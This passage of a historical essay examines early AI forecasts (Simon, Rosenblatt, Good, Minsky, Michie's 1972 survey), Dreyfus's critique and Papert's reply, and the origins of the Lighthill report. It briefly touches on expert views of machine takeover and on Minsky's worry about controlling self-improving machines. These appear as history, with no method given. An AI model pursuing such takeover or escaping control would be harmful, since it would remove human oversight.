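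Simon gave more than one explanation for the failed chess prediction. He told Stewart that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. The *Dr. Dobb's* article recounts a similar conversation with him in the 1960s, when he seemed embarrassed by the prediction but argued that it meant ten years of serious effort. In a collection of his statements that Vox reposted in *Article* (2003), he says instead that the machines of the time were too slow. If so, more effort would have helped only by producing much better heuristics, which the people working on chess failed to find in thirty years. Simon also did not mention extra effort as a condition in 1957.

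Berliner remembered that Simon also used to defend such predictions to him, saying they were important because they galvanized a field toward certain goals. A prediction can do this without being true, so a missed date would not count against it. But this defense fits badly with what Simon told Stewart, because if the chess prediction had galvanized researchers, the increase in effort would have come.

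The defense is stronger if we ignore the dates. Simon correctly predicted that computers would become the best chess players and prove important new theorems, at a time when they could do neither. The table below shows each delay past the November 1967 deadline.

| Prediction | Deadline | Fulfillment date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | November 1967 | May 1997, if beating the champion in a match counts | 29½ years |
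| Important new theorem | November 1967 | 1996 on a loose reading; May 2026 on a stricter one | About 29 years, or 58½ years |
| Music with considerable aesthetic value | November 1967 | No agreed date; Simon said before the deadline | Unknown |
| Most psychological theories as programs | November 1967 | Not by the deadline, and no agreed date since | Unknown; at least a decade on a generous reading |

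## What other early forecasts missed, and were they typical?

Between 1958 and 1970, other researchers made predictions that histories of AI still quote alongside Simon and Newell's. People often repeat them without their original qualifications, and a journalist may have invented the most extreme one.

### The perceptron in the newspapers

On July 7, 1958, the Office of Naval Research held a press conference in Washington about the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. *The machine that learned too early* (2026) recounts that Rosenblatt demonstrated the idea on an IBM 704 computer and that the New York Times ran a story the next day. According to The Conversation, the newspaper reported that the Navy expected a machine that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence."

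The perceptron was an early network of simulated neurons. Its light sensors sent signals along random connections to a layer of units, and each unit fed one of two responses, such as "square" or "circle." The machine gave the response that received the stronger total signal. During training, the experimenter forced the correct response, and the units that fed it grew stronger. A new square tended to activate many of the units that earlier squares had strengthened, so the machine could classify shapes it had never seen. That summer, Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a version with 100 units for each response would classify 85 percent of new shapes correctly after training on 100 squares and 100 circles.

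Rosenblatt began the article by announcing that people were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could identify its surroundings without human training. He imagined later versions translating speech and describing other planets. But he also wrote that nobody could expect practical applications "in the immediate future," and that the next stage might take two years or ten.

His claim about consciousness had no date either. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him as saying that "it would be possible to build brains" that reproduced on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. He claimed only that such machines could exist, whereas the Navy's version was that they were coming.

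The finished machine, the Mark I, told squares from circles with 99.8 percent accuracy and learned from 20 examples to distinguish the letters X and E. The computer scientist Kilian Weinberger says in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* that people in 1958 heard "You can build a brain," although the machine imitated only a single neuron. His account comes almost seventy years later, so it is weak evidence of what they believed.

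At least one expert was unimpressed within months. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former codebreaker, lectured on the perceptron at IBM that December. In the published version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems. The first contributions he credited to Rosenblatt were a good name and a lot of publicity, which had helped bring in a $100,000 grant. Good's doubts did not extend to the whole subject, and he remained one of the most optimistic forecasters of intelligent machines.

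### Two forecasts from 1960

Herbert Gelernter of IBM wrote a program that proved theorems in high school geometry. It stored a diagram as coordinates and measured two triangles in the diagram before trying to prove them congruent, so it avoided trying to prove many false statements. In 1960 Gelernter expected machines to be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. But nobody extended his method to other subjects, and a decade after the 1963 deadline theorem-proving programs were still impractical for important mathematics. The forecast clearly missed, whether the standard is "interesting" or Simon's "important," though both are hard to judge.

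Simon's much more famous forecast of the same year was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate its boldness because they leave out the surrounding passage. Simon predicts there that people will keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI.

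The passage does not support that doubt very well, because a worker can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine does better. Suppose a machine can write 100 letters or dig two holes in an hour, while a person can write five letters or dig one hole. The machine is better at both jobs, but each hole it digs means 50 fewer letters, while each hole the person digs means only five fewer. So it makes sense for the person to dig. Simon himself separates the two points, saying first what machines will be capable of "technologically" and then what people will still do "economically."

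Other passages that Simon wrote in 1960, some of which Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM, also support the bolder reading. Simon expected machines to be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years," and to match the brain's abilities to solve problems and handle information "within the next decade." He expected people to keep working, with fewer of them as scientists and executives and more as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant), so the common impression that he predicted mass unemployment by 1980 is wrong.

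### Minsky's lifetime and Good's moving date

Marvin Minsky usually gave longer and vaguer deadlines. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Minsky was 33 at the time and died in 2016. His forecast was plainly too hopeful, but the word "may" makes it hard to call false. In 1967 he wrote more definitely that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved." If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast had failed by 1997.

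Minsky could also be cautious. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes him on machines with intuition and consciousness: "it is hard to say how close we are to this threshold." He went further in the 1961 panel discussion with John Pierce, where he said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence "in fairly broad areas." Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than that computer. A historian could make Minsky look reckless or sensible by choosing which of these remarks to quote.

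Good was more precise, and he changed his estimate several times. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." He expected it to design still better machines in what he called an intelligence explosion, which he thought could be dangerous. His 1959 forecast was for "a really useful" artificial brain, but he thought such a brain would have to be nearly good enough to start the explosion, so it is reasonable to compare all four forecasts.

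| Year of forecast | Good's estimate | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989) | 13 to 30 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | More likely than not before the end of the century | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | About 1994, give or take 10 years | 14 to 34 |

Good's 1959 estimate of 20 years assumed that someone would build an artificial brain within 100 years, which he thought was more likely than not. Histories that give only the 20-year figure omit this condition and his margin of error.

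In 1962 he supported his guess with an argument about cost. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. He put the total at $10^(8.7 ± 1), or about $50 million to $5 billion. The argument explains why the later stages might follow quickly, but gives no reason to expect the lizard-level machine soon.

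In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good wrote that by about 1980 the achievements of people working closely with computers would probably attract large grants for further development. That is hard to reconcile with a finished machine in 1978. His central estimate was 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away by 1970, so the predicted date had slipped by more years than had passed. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he still expected the machine "within a few decades."

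Good handled uncertainty better than Simon did, because he gave ranges and revised them. But the revisions were too small. Even the latest year in his 1970 range, 2004, passed without an ultraintelligent machine.

### Did Minsky say "three to eight years"?

The most extreme forecast associated with the founders appeared in *Life* magazine on November 20, 1970, in an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot built at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being," able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Within months it would reach genius level, and soon after that its powers would be "incalculable."

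As soon as the article appeared, Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up." Another researcher, Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Raphael also said that Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, although nobody had demonstrated anything for him because the laboratory was changing computers.

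The article also contains errors that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name as "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald." He wrote that with the right equipment the robot could travel around the moon for months without instructions from Earth, and even bridge crevices with planks. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

The denial also warrants caution. Minsky had an obvious interest in disowning the quotation, and Muehlhauser could not consult the rebuttal and asks whether anyone still has a copy. In the 1997 interview, Minsky said that in 1970 he had held a view he called realism, that an intelligent machine might take "from four to four hundred years." But the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this range dates from 1981.

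The quotation is too unreliable to use as evidence of what Minsky believed. It gives a much shorter deadline than the "generation" he wrote about three years earlier, and the reporter was careless with simple facts. But it is good evidence of what readers of a popular magazine were told. If they lost faith in AI when 1978 passed, the quotation could have contributed, even if Minsky never made the forecast. People still repeat it as fact. The Conversation, for example, says that "experts like Marvin Minsky" claimed such a machine would exist by the mid-to-late 1970s.

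Darrach reported that other AI researchers found Minsky's timetable too optimistic and commonly said they needed 15 years, although these remarks are no more reliable than the rest of his reporting. He also wrote that many computer scientists, mostly hardware engineers, considered talk of independent machines to be "cybernetic hoopla." If he was right, many people in computing already considered such talk hype in 1970, before the article's deadline had passed.

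### Researchers who made no such promises

Claude Shannon, who was as eminent as any of the optimists, said at the 1961 panel discussion that attempts to simulate thought had met with only "qualified success." Computers were good at long calculations but bad at recognizing patterns and exercising judgment, and he suspected that these would require a different type of computer. He described a chart on which his colleague Ed Moore had placed computer scientists by how far they believed computers could think, from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought they were already close to thinking. Moore put Shannon slightly to the believers' side of the center.

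In 1963 Shannon expected "remarkable advances" in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. But he expected few spectacular results from networks of simulated neurons in that time, because even with ten billion artificial neurons, nobody would know how to connect them.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed in 1960 that people and computers should work as partners, with people setting the goals and machines doing the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That would leave about 15 years to use the partnership, but Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500." He later ran the ARPA office that funded much of AI, so at least one of the field's most important sponsors did not rely on Simon's dates.

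John McCarthy is a less certain example of caution. In 1977 he said that human-level AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project," with the Einsteins first, and would take five to 500 years. That range is almost impossible to prove wrong within anyone's lifetime, and he gave it after the early forecasts had failed. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that when McCarthy started his Stanford laboratory in 1963, he aimed to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which seemed plausible then. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy began with expectations similar to Simon's and Minsky's.

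### The survey of 1972

The earliest known survey of experts is by Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. He reported it in *Nature* in February 1973. According to Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field answered questions in 1972. One asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level." Michie published the answers as a graph, and Muehlhauser gives the percentages from a more readable presentation of the same results:

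| Expected wait | Corresponding dates | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. The middle respondent expected human-level machines between 1992 and 2022, or around 2014 if the answers in that range were evenly spread. Simon's 1960 forecast of twenty years would have put him among the most optimistic 27 percent. A plurality chose the longest wait, even though the respondents worked in or near the field and might have been expected to believe in it.

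The comparison with 1960 is imperfect. By 1972 Simon's chess deadline was five years past, and some respondents may have become more cautious because of it. There is no earlier survey to show whether they had. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody asked respondents how confident they were, so an answer of 1990 could have come from someone who was certain of it or from someone who thought it only slightly more likely than 2030. Michie said that there was no objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop and that he could only record opinions.

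He also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible," most of the rest called it "substantial," and a few chose "overwhelming." So in 1972, after several famous forecasts had failed, roughly half of these experts still took the possibility seriously when asked. This counts against the idea that the failures had made the subject absurd to everyone who knew about them. But the question was about an eventual takeover, and people can consider a danger substantial without expecting it soon or doing anything about it.

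### What the collections of forecasts can show

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions resembled both those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had failed. The most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Simon's twenty years and Good's estimates from 1959 and 1970 fall within that range, so the founders' optimism was fairly typical of people who publish such predictions.

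Such an analysis can't show what people who published no dates believed. Muehlhauser raises this problem about a related collection of 65 individual forecasts, which contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute originally assembled. He sorted them into four groups:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s.
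- 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a writer interested in the future of technology, conducted in 2011 and 2012.
- 29 came from other people.

These figures add up to 75 rather than 65. Muehlhauser also says the first three groups make up about 70 percent of the collection. Those groups contain 46 forecasts, which is 71 percent of 65 but only 61 percent of 75, so the figure for the last group should probably be 19.

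The collection includes only five forecasts from the founding period, too few to measure the opinion of the field. The contractors probably collected the forecasts that were easiest to find, and searchers with different professional contacts might have found others. Muehlhauser found several suitable forecasts that they had missed. He also often found that later accounts of a prediction did not match the original, which matters because the contractors assembled much of the collection without checking original sources.

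He read or skimmed several histories of AI and then looked up the predictions in context. This is a good way to catch misquotations, but it depends on one reader's judgment, and context can be read in more than one way, as with Simon in 1960.

### How typical the famous forecasts were

Most early AI researchers never published a date for the arrival of human-level machines. According to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention the timing at all. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group had roughly 600 members in 1969, by Haigh's figures, while the famous forecasts came from about half a dozen people.

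It is hard to know what researchers who published no forecasts expected. Muehlhauser suggests that those who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to write about it than those who expected it. If so, the published forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was. But some researchers who wrote only about programs may also have shared Simon's hopes. The 1972 survey suggests that a substantial minority did, and the proportion may have been higher before the first deadlines passed.

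The forecasts were probably typical of the field's most prominent optimists, and more optimistic than the average researcher's. But the prominent optimists mattered more to sponsors and the public than the average researcher did. Simon and Minsky ran two of the three leading laboratories, and reporters went to people like them for quotations. An outsider who judged AI by its best-known forecasts was using a biased sample, but the 1960s had no survey that could have corrected the bias.

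## What did Dreyfus argue against the early claims?

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, did more than any other outsider to hold AI researchers to their best-known forecasts. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate its AI research, which Newell and Simon led. Dreyfus gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964. RAND issued the written version, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in December 1965, and it sold widely. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer of RAND had expected an impartial critic and was surprised by an attack on the field's foundations. He delayed the paper but decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason not to publish it.

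Mortimer Taube, a librarian and designer of indexing systems, made a case against thinking machines before Dreyfus did, in *Computers and Common Sense* (1961). Taube argued that machines manipulate formal symbols and that meaning is not formal, so thinking machines were a myth. His case was weaker than Dreyfus's because it relied on this general point and did less to show where actual programs went wrong, while Dreyfus went through the programs one field at a time. Dreyfus's 43 references do not include Taube's book.

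Dreyfus made two independent arguments in his paper. The first, based on the field's record, was that AI had stagnated since its early successes. The second was that people handle information in ways that nobody can, even in principle, program on a digital computer.

### The record up to 1965

Dreyfus opened with Simon's 1957 predictions. Their deadline was still two years away, so he said it was too early for a final test, but he thought enough time had passed to compare them with progress. He reviewed four fields and found that in three of them an early success was followed by unexpected difficulties.

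Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion. But Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in October 1960, and Dreyfus found no sign of improvement since then. The General Problem Solver had solved puzzles such as getting three missionaries and three cannibals safely across a river, but in December 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organizing such programs remained at least partly unsolved.

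Translation had gone worse. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger, later at Harvard's computing laboratory, produced a mechanical dictionary that replaced Russian words with English ones. Over the next decade, five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation, and researchers learned mainly how complicated language is. Oettinger eventually called the outlook "grim," and the Harvard laboratory dropped its work on Russian.

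The fourth field, pattern recognition, had started late and had no easy early successes, though some programs could read Morse code or hand-printed letters. Forecasts in the field were still wrong. In August 1957, Edwin Reifler expected that within about two years a machine would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reported that the best estimates for a reliable print reader were now five years. Oettinger wrote in 1963 that such machines would handle only very uniform type in the foreseeable future.

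Some deadlines had already passed when Dreyfus wrote. He singled out Herbert Gelernter's forecast of interesting theorems in number theory by 1963 as the first one short enough to be "already totally discredited." The credibility hypothesis requires this kind of evidence, in which a critic publicly names particular forecasts and their dates. Dreyfus also insisted that the field was falling short of its own researchers' expectations, not of excessive demands from outsiders.

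Dreyfus could not tell from the record why progress had slowed. He suggested that AI might be like approaching the speed of light, where each gain takes more effort than the last, or like climbing a tree to reach the moon. Eight years of disappointing programs were consistent with both, and also with a third explanation, that the computers were too small and the researchers too few. To conclude that AI was like climbing the tree, Dreyfus needed his argument from principle.

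### Three human abilities

Dreyfus called the first ability fringe consciousness, meaning awareness of things a person takes into account without attending to them. His example came from a chess player whom Simon had asked to think aloud. The player began, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended," and only then started working through moves. Dreyfus called noticing the piece "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out." Simon argued that the player had searched unconsciously before he noticed the piece. Dreyfus asked why, if unconscious search was so fast and accurate, the player didn't continue it until the best move came to him.

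Essence/accident discrimination is the ability to see what matters in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a planning program for logic problems that ignored minor details at first. It used twelve rules for changing one expression into another. They classed eight as essential, such as reducing "P or P" to "P," and four as inessential, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P." Dreyfus pointed out that they had made this division before the program ran, so people had supplied the insight. Another program might make the division, but it would need its own way to identify what was essential, and so on without end.

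Ambiguity tolerance is the ability to interpret words only as precisely as the situation requires. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or "stand one mile away" when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. In both cases the meaning is still vague, but it is exact enough to act on. Dreyfus thought a computer would have to remove all the ambiguity. Since each word's meaning depends on the others, it could not settle the meaning of any word without first settling the others.

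Dreyfus used an example from Bar-Hillel to argue that understanding a sentence can also require facts about the world. The sentence "The box was in the pen" comes from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit into a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out, and dismissed the idea of giving a computer a universal encyclopedia.

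Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical device that processes information, including a brain. He dismissed this possibility as useless in practice, because nobody knew the equations for the brain and solving even the simplest of them would take far too long. Much of his argument from principle therefore depended on an estimate of what was practical.

### Four kinds of task and the first-step fallacy

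Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four kinds, which the table lists in the order he used in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the expanded version of his argument. "Formal" here means that someone can state the rules and the relevant facts completely.

| Kind of activity | Examples | What Dreyfus expected from digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorizing nonsense syllables, word-for-word translation | Success |
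| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, elementary logic | Success |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, harder theorems | Limited success |
| Nonformal | Understanding language, riddles, recognizing distorted patterns | Failure |

Dreyfus thought researchers had taken success with simple kinds of task as a sign of progress toward the harder kinds. Armer, who had delayed Dreyfus's paper, had described intelligence as a continuum. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the first major anthology of AI papers in 1963, placed existing programs at its low end and saw no reason why programs should not reach the human level. They defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal." Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon.

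Dreyfus later called the assumption that success on a simple task is the first step on a continuous path to general intelligence the "first-step fallacy", a name he credited to Bar-Hillel. Bar-Hillel had described how it arose in machine translation, where researchers quickly solved many problems and thought a working system was near. But they had solved the easiest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

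This is a good objection to Simon's reasoning in 1957, when he generalized from a handful of programs to the whole range of human problems. But it can't show that a particular first step leads nowhere. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds and did lead to airliners. Someone watching in 1903 would have needed a separate reason to compare it to climbing a tree to reach the moon, as would someone watching chess programs in 1965.

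### Papert's reply

The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, wrote the fullest reply to Dreyfus. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a memo marked as an unfinished draft, Papert (1968) called Dreyfus's facts "almost always wrong." Papert was defending his own field and his tone was contemptuous, but many of his points are easy to check.

Papert objected that Dreyfus had judged all possible programs by a few small early ones. Most of Dreyfus's examples came from the 1963 anthology, which collected the field's earliest work. Each of these programs had taken less effort than designing a new programming language, and the chess program that lost to a child had played only five or six games, so it was almost certainly full of errors. Papert asked whether such a program played badly because it was a computer or because it was an "ignorant computer." He also thought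 Dreyfus mistook a maturing science for a stagnant one. He compared the field to aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole airplanes but later contributors might be metallurgists who could do neither.

Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored computing capacity, writing that Dreyfus's theory had room for "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous.'" His best example was checkers. Dreyfus had said that checkers differed in kind from chess because a program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. But a checkers player has about seven legal moves on average, so looking twenty moves ahead means examining 7²⁰ lines, or about 80,000 trillion. At one line per microsecond, a computer would need some 2,500 years. Papert allowed that Dreyfus might have meant only some lines, but chess programs could also follow a few forced lines that far. He argued that the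 two games therefore differed in degree, and that a machine a thousand or a million times larger might do at chess what Samuel's had done at checkers.

He answered the argument from principle partly with counterexamples. To the supposed circle of words that fix one another's meaning, he replied with two equations:

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Neither equation determines x or y by itself, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1. The example shows that a computer need not get stuck in a circle when things depend on each other, though it does not solve the problem of understanding language. Dreyfus had also used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. He said that a machine scanning the lines point by point would "simply perceive the lines as equal." But Papert reported that some real programs made the same error as people.

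In another example, Dreyfus argued that someone betting on a horse race can take account of an unexpected fact, such as that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, while a machine that considered every such fact would never finish. Papert replied that people overlook relevant facts too, so the example held computers to a standard that people don't meet.

In the last chapter, Papert defended Simon against Dreyfus's charge that he had hidden the difficulties with chess and had suggested, in an article of October 1962, that his chess prediction had nearly come true. Papert said the article was about an experiment with rules that people could follow by hand to find checkmates, not about a chess-playing computer. Four months later, Newell and his colleagues described existing chess programs as "mediocre," and Dreyfus himself quoted them. Papert is right that the charge of concealment was poorly supported,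 but the 1958 claim that only a moderate extrapolation was needed was still far too optimistic.

Dreyfus made Norbert Wiener look more credulous than he was by quoting his overconfident 1959 remark about chess machines without the sentence that followed it. Papert also supplied that missing sentence, in which Wiener said that when such machines go wrong they "will go very wrong and commit absurdities."

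One of Papert's corrections helps Dreyfus's wider case, because it gives a small but clear example of a researcher, rather than a journalist, repeating an exaggerated result. Dreyfus had mocked the British cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby for praising a computer's "new" proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The proof compares the triangle ABC with its own mirror image, ACB. Papert explained that no program had found it. Minsky had worked through some proposed rules by hand in 1956, and as people repeated the story, they began to describe the rules as a program and then to credit a computer with inventing the proof.

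### The chess game

While one of Dreyfus's later papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play MacHack, Richard Greenblatt's chess program at MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a single comment, taken from his 1965 paper: "no chess program can play even amateur chess." Dreyfus protested that he was stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

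The original sentence supports him. Dreyfus wrote that "still" no program could do this, with Simon's deadline only two years away. That was a little harsh even for 1965, since he had quoted a description of Alex Bernstein's 1957 program as playing "passable amateur games." But he did not say that no computer would ever beat him or an amateur.

Dreyfus's wider claims about chess were bolder. He wrote that there would "always be games that people can win and machines cannot," though he called this only a practical objection. He then argued that a program with ever finer definitions of "danger" would end up in a loop, because judging whether one piece is in danger depends on judging others. He said the limits would then be a matter of principle. In his summary, he wrote that any "significant developments" in the harder kinds of activity would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer.

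MacHack's win over Dreyfus did not refute his broader case, because the program was no stronger than a good high school or club player. The win did more to weaken his argument from the field's record. He had found that chess programs had barely improved in nine years, and within about two more years one could beat him. Deep Blue, a digital computer, settled whether such machines could play chess at the highest level when it beat the world champion in 1997.

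### How the arguments look now

Later writers have treated Dreyfus better than Papert did. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh quote the historian Daniel Crevier, who wrote in 1993 that time had proven "the accuracy and perceptiveness of some of Dreyfus's comments." Crevier thought researchers might have acted on them much earlier if Dreyfus had been less aggressive. Armstrong and his colleagues agree that Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and for the right reasons, including the difficulty of ambiguity and the importance of unconscious processes. They think he erred mainly by going to extremes, especially in suggesting that computers might be near the limit of what they could do.

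One critic compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock, since someone who always answers "never" will be right whenever progress is slow, and one success is little evidence for his method. This is a fair warning against treating him as a prophet, but Dreyfus did expect computers to succeed at simple formal problems, and he gave reasons that others could test separately from his conclusion.

Dreyfus's argument from AI's record was largely sound as a description of the field in 1965. Translation remained poor for decades, and chess took thirty years longer than Simon had predicted. The argument was much weaker as a forecast, because it treated slow progress as evidence that the field was near its limit. This reverses the first-step fallacy, which treats early success as evidence of eventual success.

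Dreyfus's argument from principle has failed in the form he gave it. Digital computers now recognize faces, translate in context and work out that "pen" means a playpen in Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen." They have also proved important new theorems, which he thought would take intuition as well as calculation. In his 1972 book, he based more of his argument on the body, saying that people know what is relevant because they have physical needs and skills, but programs without bodies now interpret everyday language.

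Dreyfus's defenders can point to his remark, in the summary of the 1965 paper, that progress would have to await a new sort of computer whose only existing prototype was "the little-understood human brain." He liked Claude Shannon's suggestion that such a machine might work with patterns and "vague similarities," and that its individual components would not carry out simple, easily described functions. This is a good description of a neural network, which learns from examples and spreads what it has learned over a very large number of connections, few of which mean anything separately. In a later essay, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and his brother presented AI as having begun with two opposed visions of what computers could be, and as having come back to that choice.

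The success of neural networks supports Dreyfus's view that programmers could not capture everyday intelligence by writing down explicit rules. Networks that play chess also resemble his account of human players. AlphaZero's network picks out promising moves and a search works through their consequences, which is close to what Dreyfus called "zeroing in" and "counting out."

But these networks run on digital computers, and Dreyfus had said that a different kind of machine would be needed. He accepted that a digital computer could simulate such a machine, but then ruled this out because he assumed the simulation would have to follow the brain's physics and chemistry. Networks of greatly simplified neurons turned out to be enough for many of the tasks he thought impossible. He had less excuse for missing this than it may seem, because Frank Rosenblatt had demonstrated the perceptron on an ordinary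 IBM computer in 1958. None of Dreyfus's 43 references is to Rosenblatt's work.

In his 1972 book, Dreyfus left more room for learning. He said he had argued only against programming a fully formed adult intelligence. Whether a "child computer" could reach that level by learning was, he said, beyond current understanding, though he doubted it. People who now say he was vindicated tend to overlook the difference between hand-written rules and digital computers. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes the renewed interest in Dreyfus's argument and counters it with Papert's reply.

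### Danger from capable machines

In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus asked how far people could program a digital computer to play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognize patterns. He set aside questions about what more advanced robots would be like, because he thought philosophers who asked them were assuming that such machines existed or soon would. His argument therefore concerns how likely it is that someone will build a superhuman machine. It does not address what would happen if someone did, including whether the machine would be dangerous.

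In the introduction to his 1972 book, Dreyfus quoted an editorial in which Minsky imagined machines that improve their own ability to solve problems. Minsky thought this could lead to "a spiral of acceleration" and that it might be hard to perfect a reliable "governor" to restrain it. Fourteen years had passed since Simon's predictions of 1957, Dreyfus wrote, and now "we are being warned that it may soon be difficult to control our robots." He said it was high time to measure the original prophecy against reality.

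Dreyfus responded to a warning about controlling self-improving machines by pointing to missed forecasts, which is how people responded to such warnings according to the credibility hypothesis. He argued that nobody was about to build these machines, not that they would be safe. He also grouped the warning with the forecasts in *Life*'s article about the robot Shakey, an article whose quotations Minsky had disowned. But Dreyfus had rejected the field's claims in 1965, before the deadline for Simon's forecasts, so their failure in 1967 gave him a better argument for a doubt he already held.

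## What did the Lighthill report say about forecasts and machine intelligence?

The mathematician James Lighthill made a case similar to Dreyfus's, but he made it to the people who controlled AI researchers' funding. He wrote his report for the Science Research Council, the main sponsor of science in British universities, and answered new forecasts of superhuman machines by pointing to earlier ones that had failed.

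### Why the council wanted a report

In September 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill to assess AI, including "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs," according to Harper and Powell (2009), in *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir (Michael) James Lighthill FRS*. Lighthill was a Cambridge professor famous for his work on the flow of air and water, and had never worked on AI. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called his report a "highly personal view" reached after two months of reading and discussion. The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, cites an estimate of his expenses that covered 39 days at £12.60 a day. Lighthill finished revising the text in July 1972. The council published it in April 1973 with replies by four scientists, in a collection available as *Lighthill Report*, by Lighthill, Sutherland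 and colleagues (1973).

The council had a particular problem in Edinburgh, where Donald Michie, who surveyed AI experts in 1972, ran the university's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. The chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory joined him in 1967. Bushell (2025) recounts in *Brain boxes* that Gregory left in 1970 and that friction grew among the others over administrative work and access to computers. The university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group to a separate department. Michie also wanted a PDP-10, an expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used.

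Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, says the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar claims only that the council gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer," which does not prove that the council had already decided. But Lighthill clearly took an interest in the dispute. He later wrote with satisfaction that his report had allowed the university to reorganize its AI work "while Michie moved to the sidelines."

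### Two kinds of research and a bridge

Lighthill divided AI by purpose. One category, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, translating or assembling products. He wanted the council to judge it like any other engineering. That was a demanding standard, because conventional engineers had already built an automatic landing system for aircraft and convinced regulators that it would fail less than once in ten million times. Another category, the study of the central nervous system, used computer models to test theories about the brain and behavior, so psychologists and biologists could judge its value.

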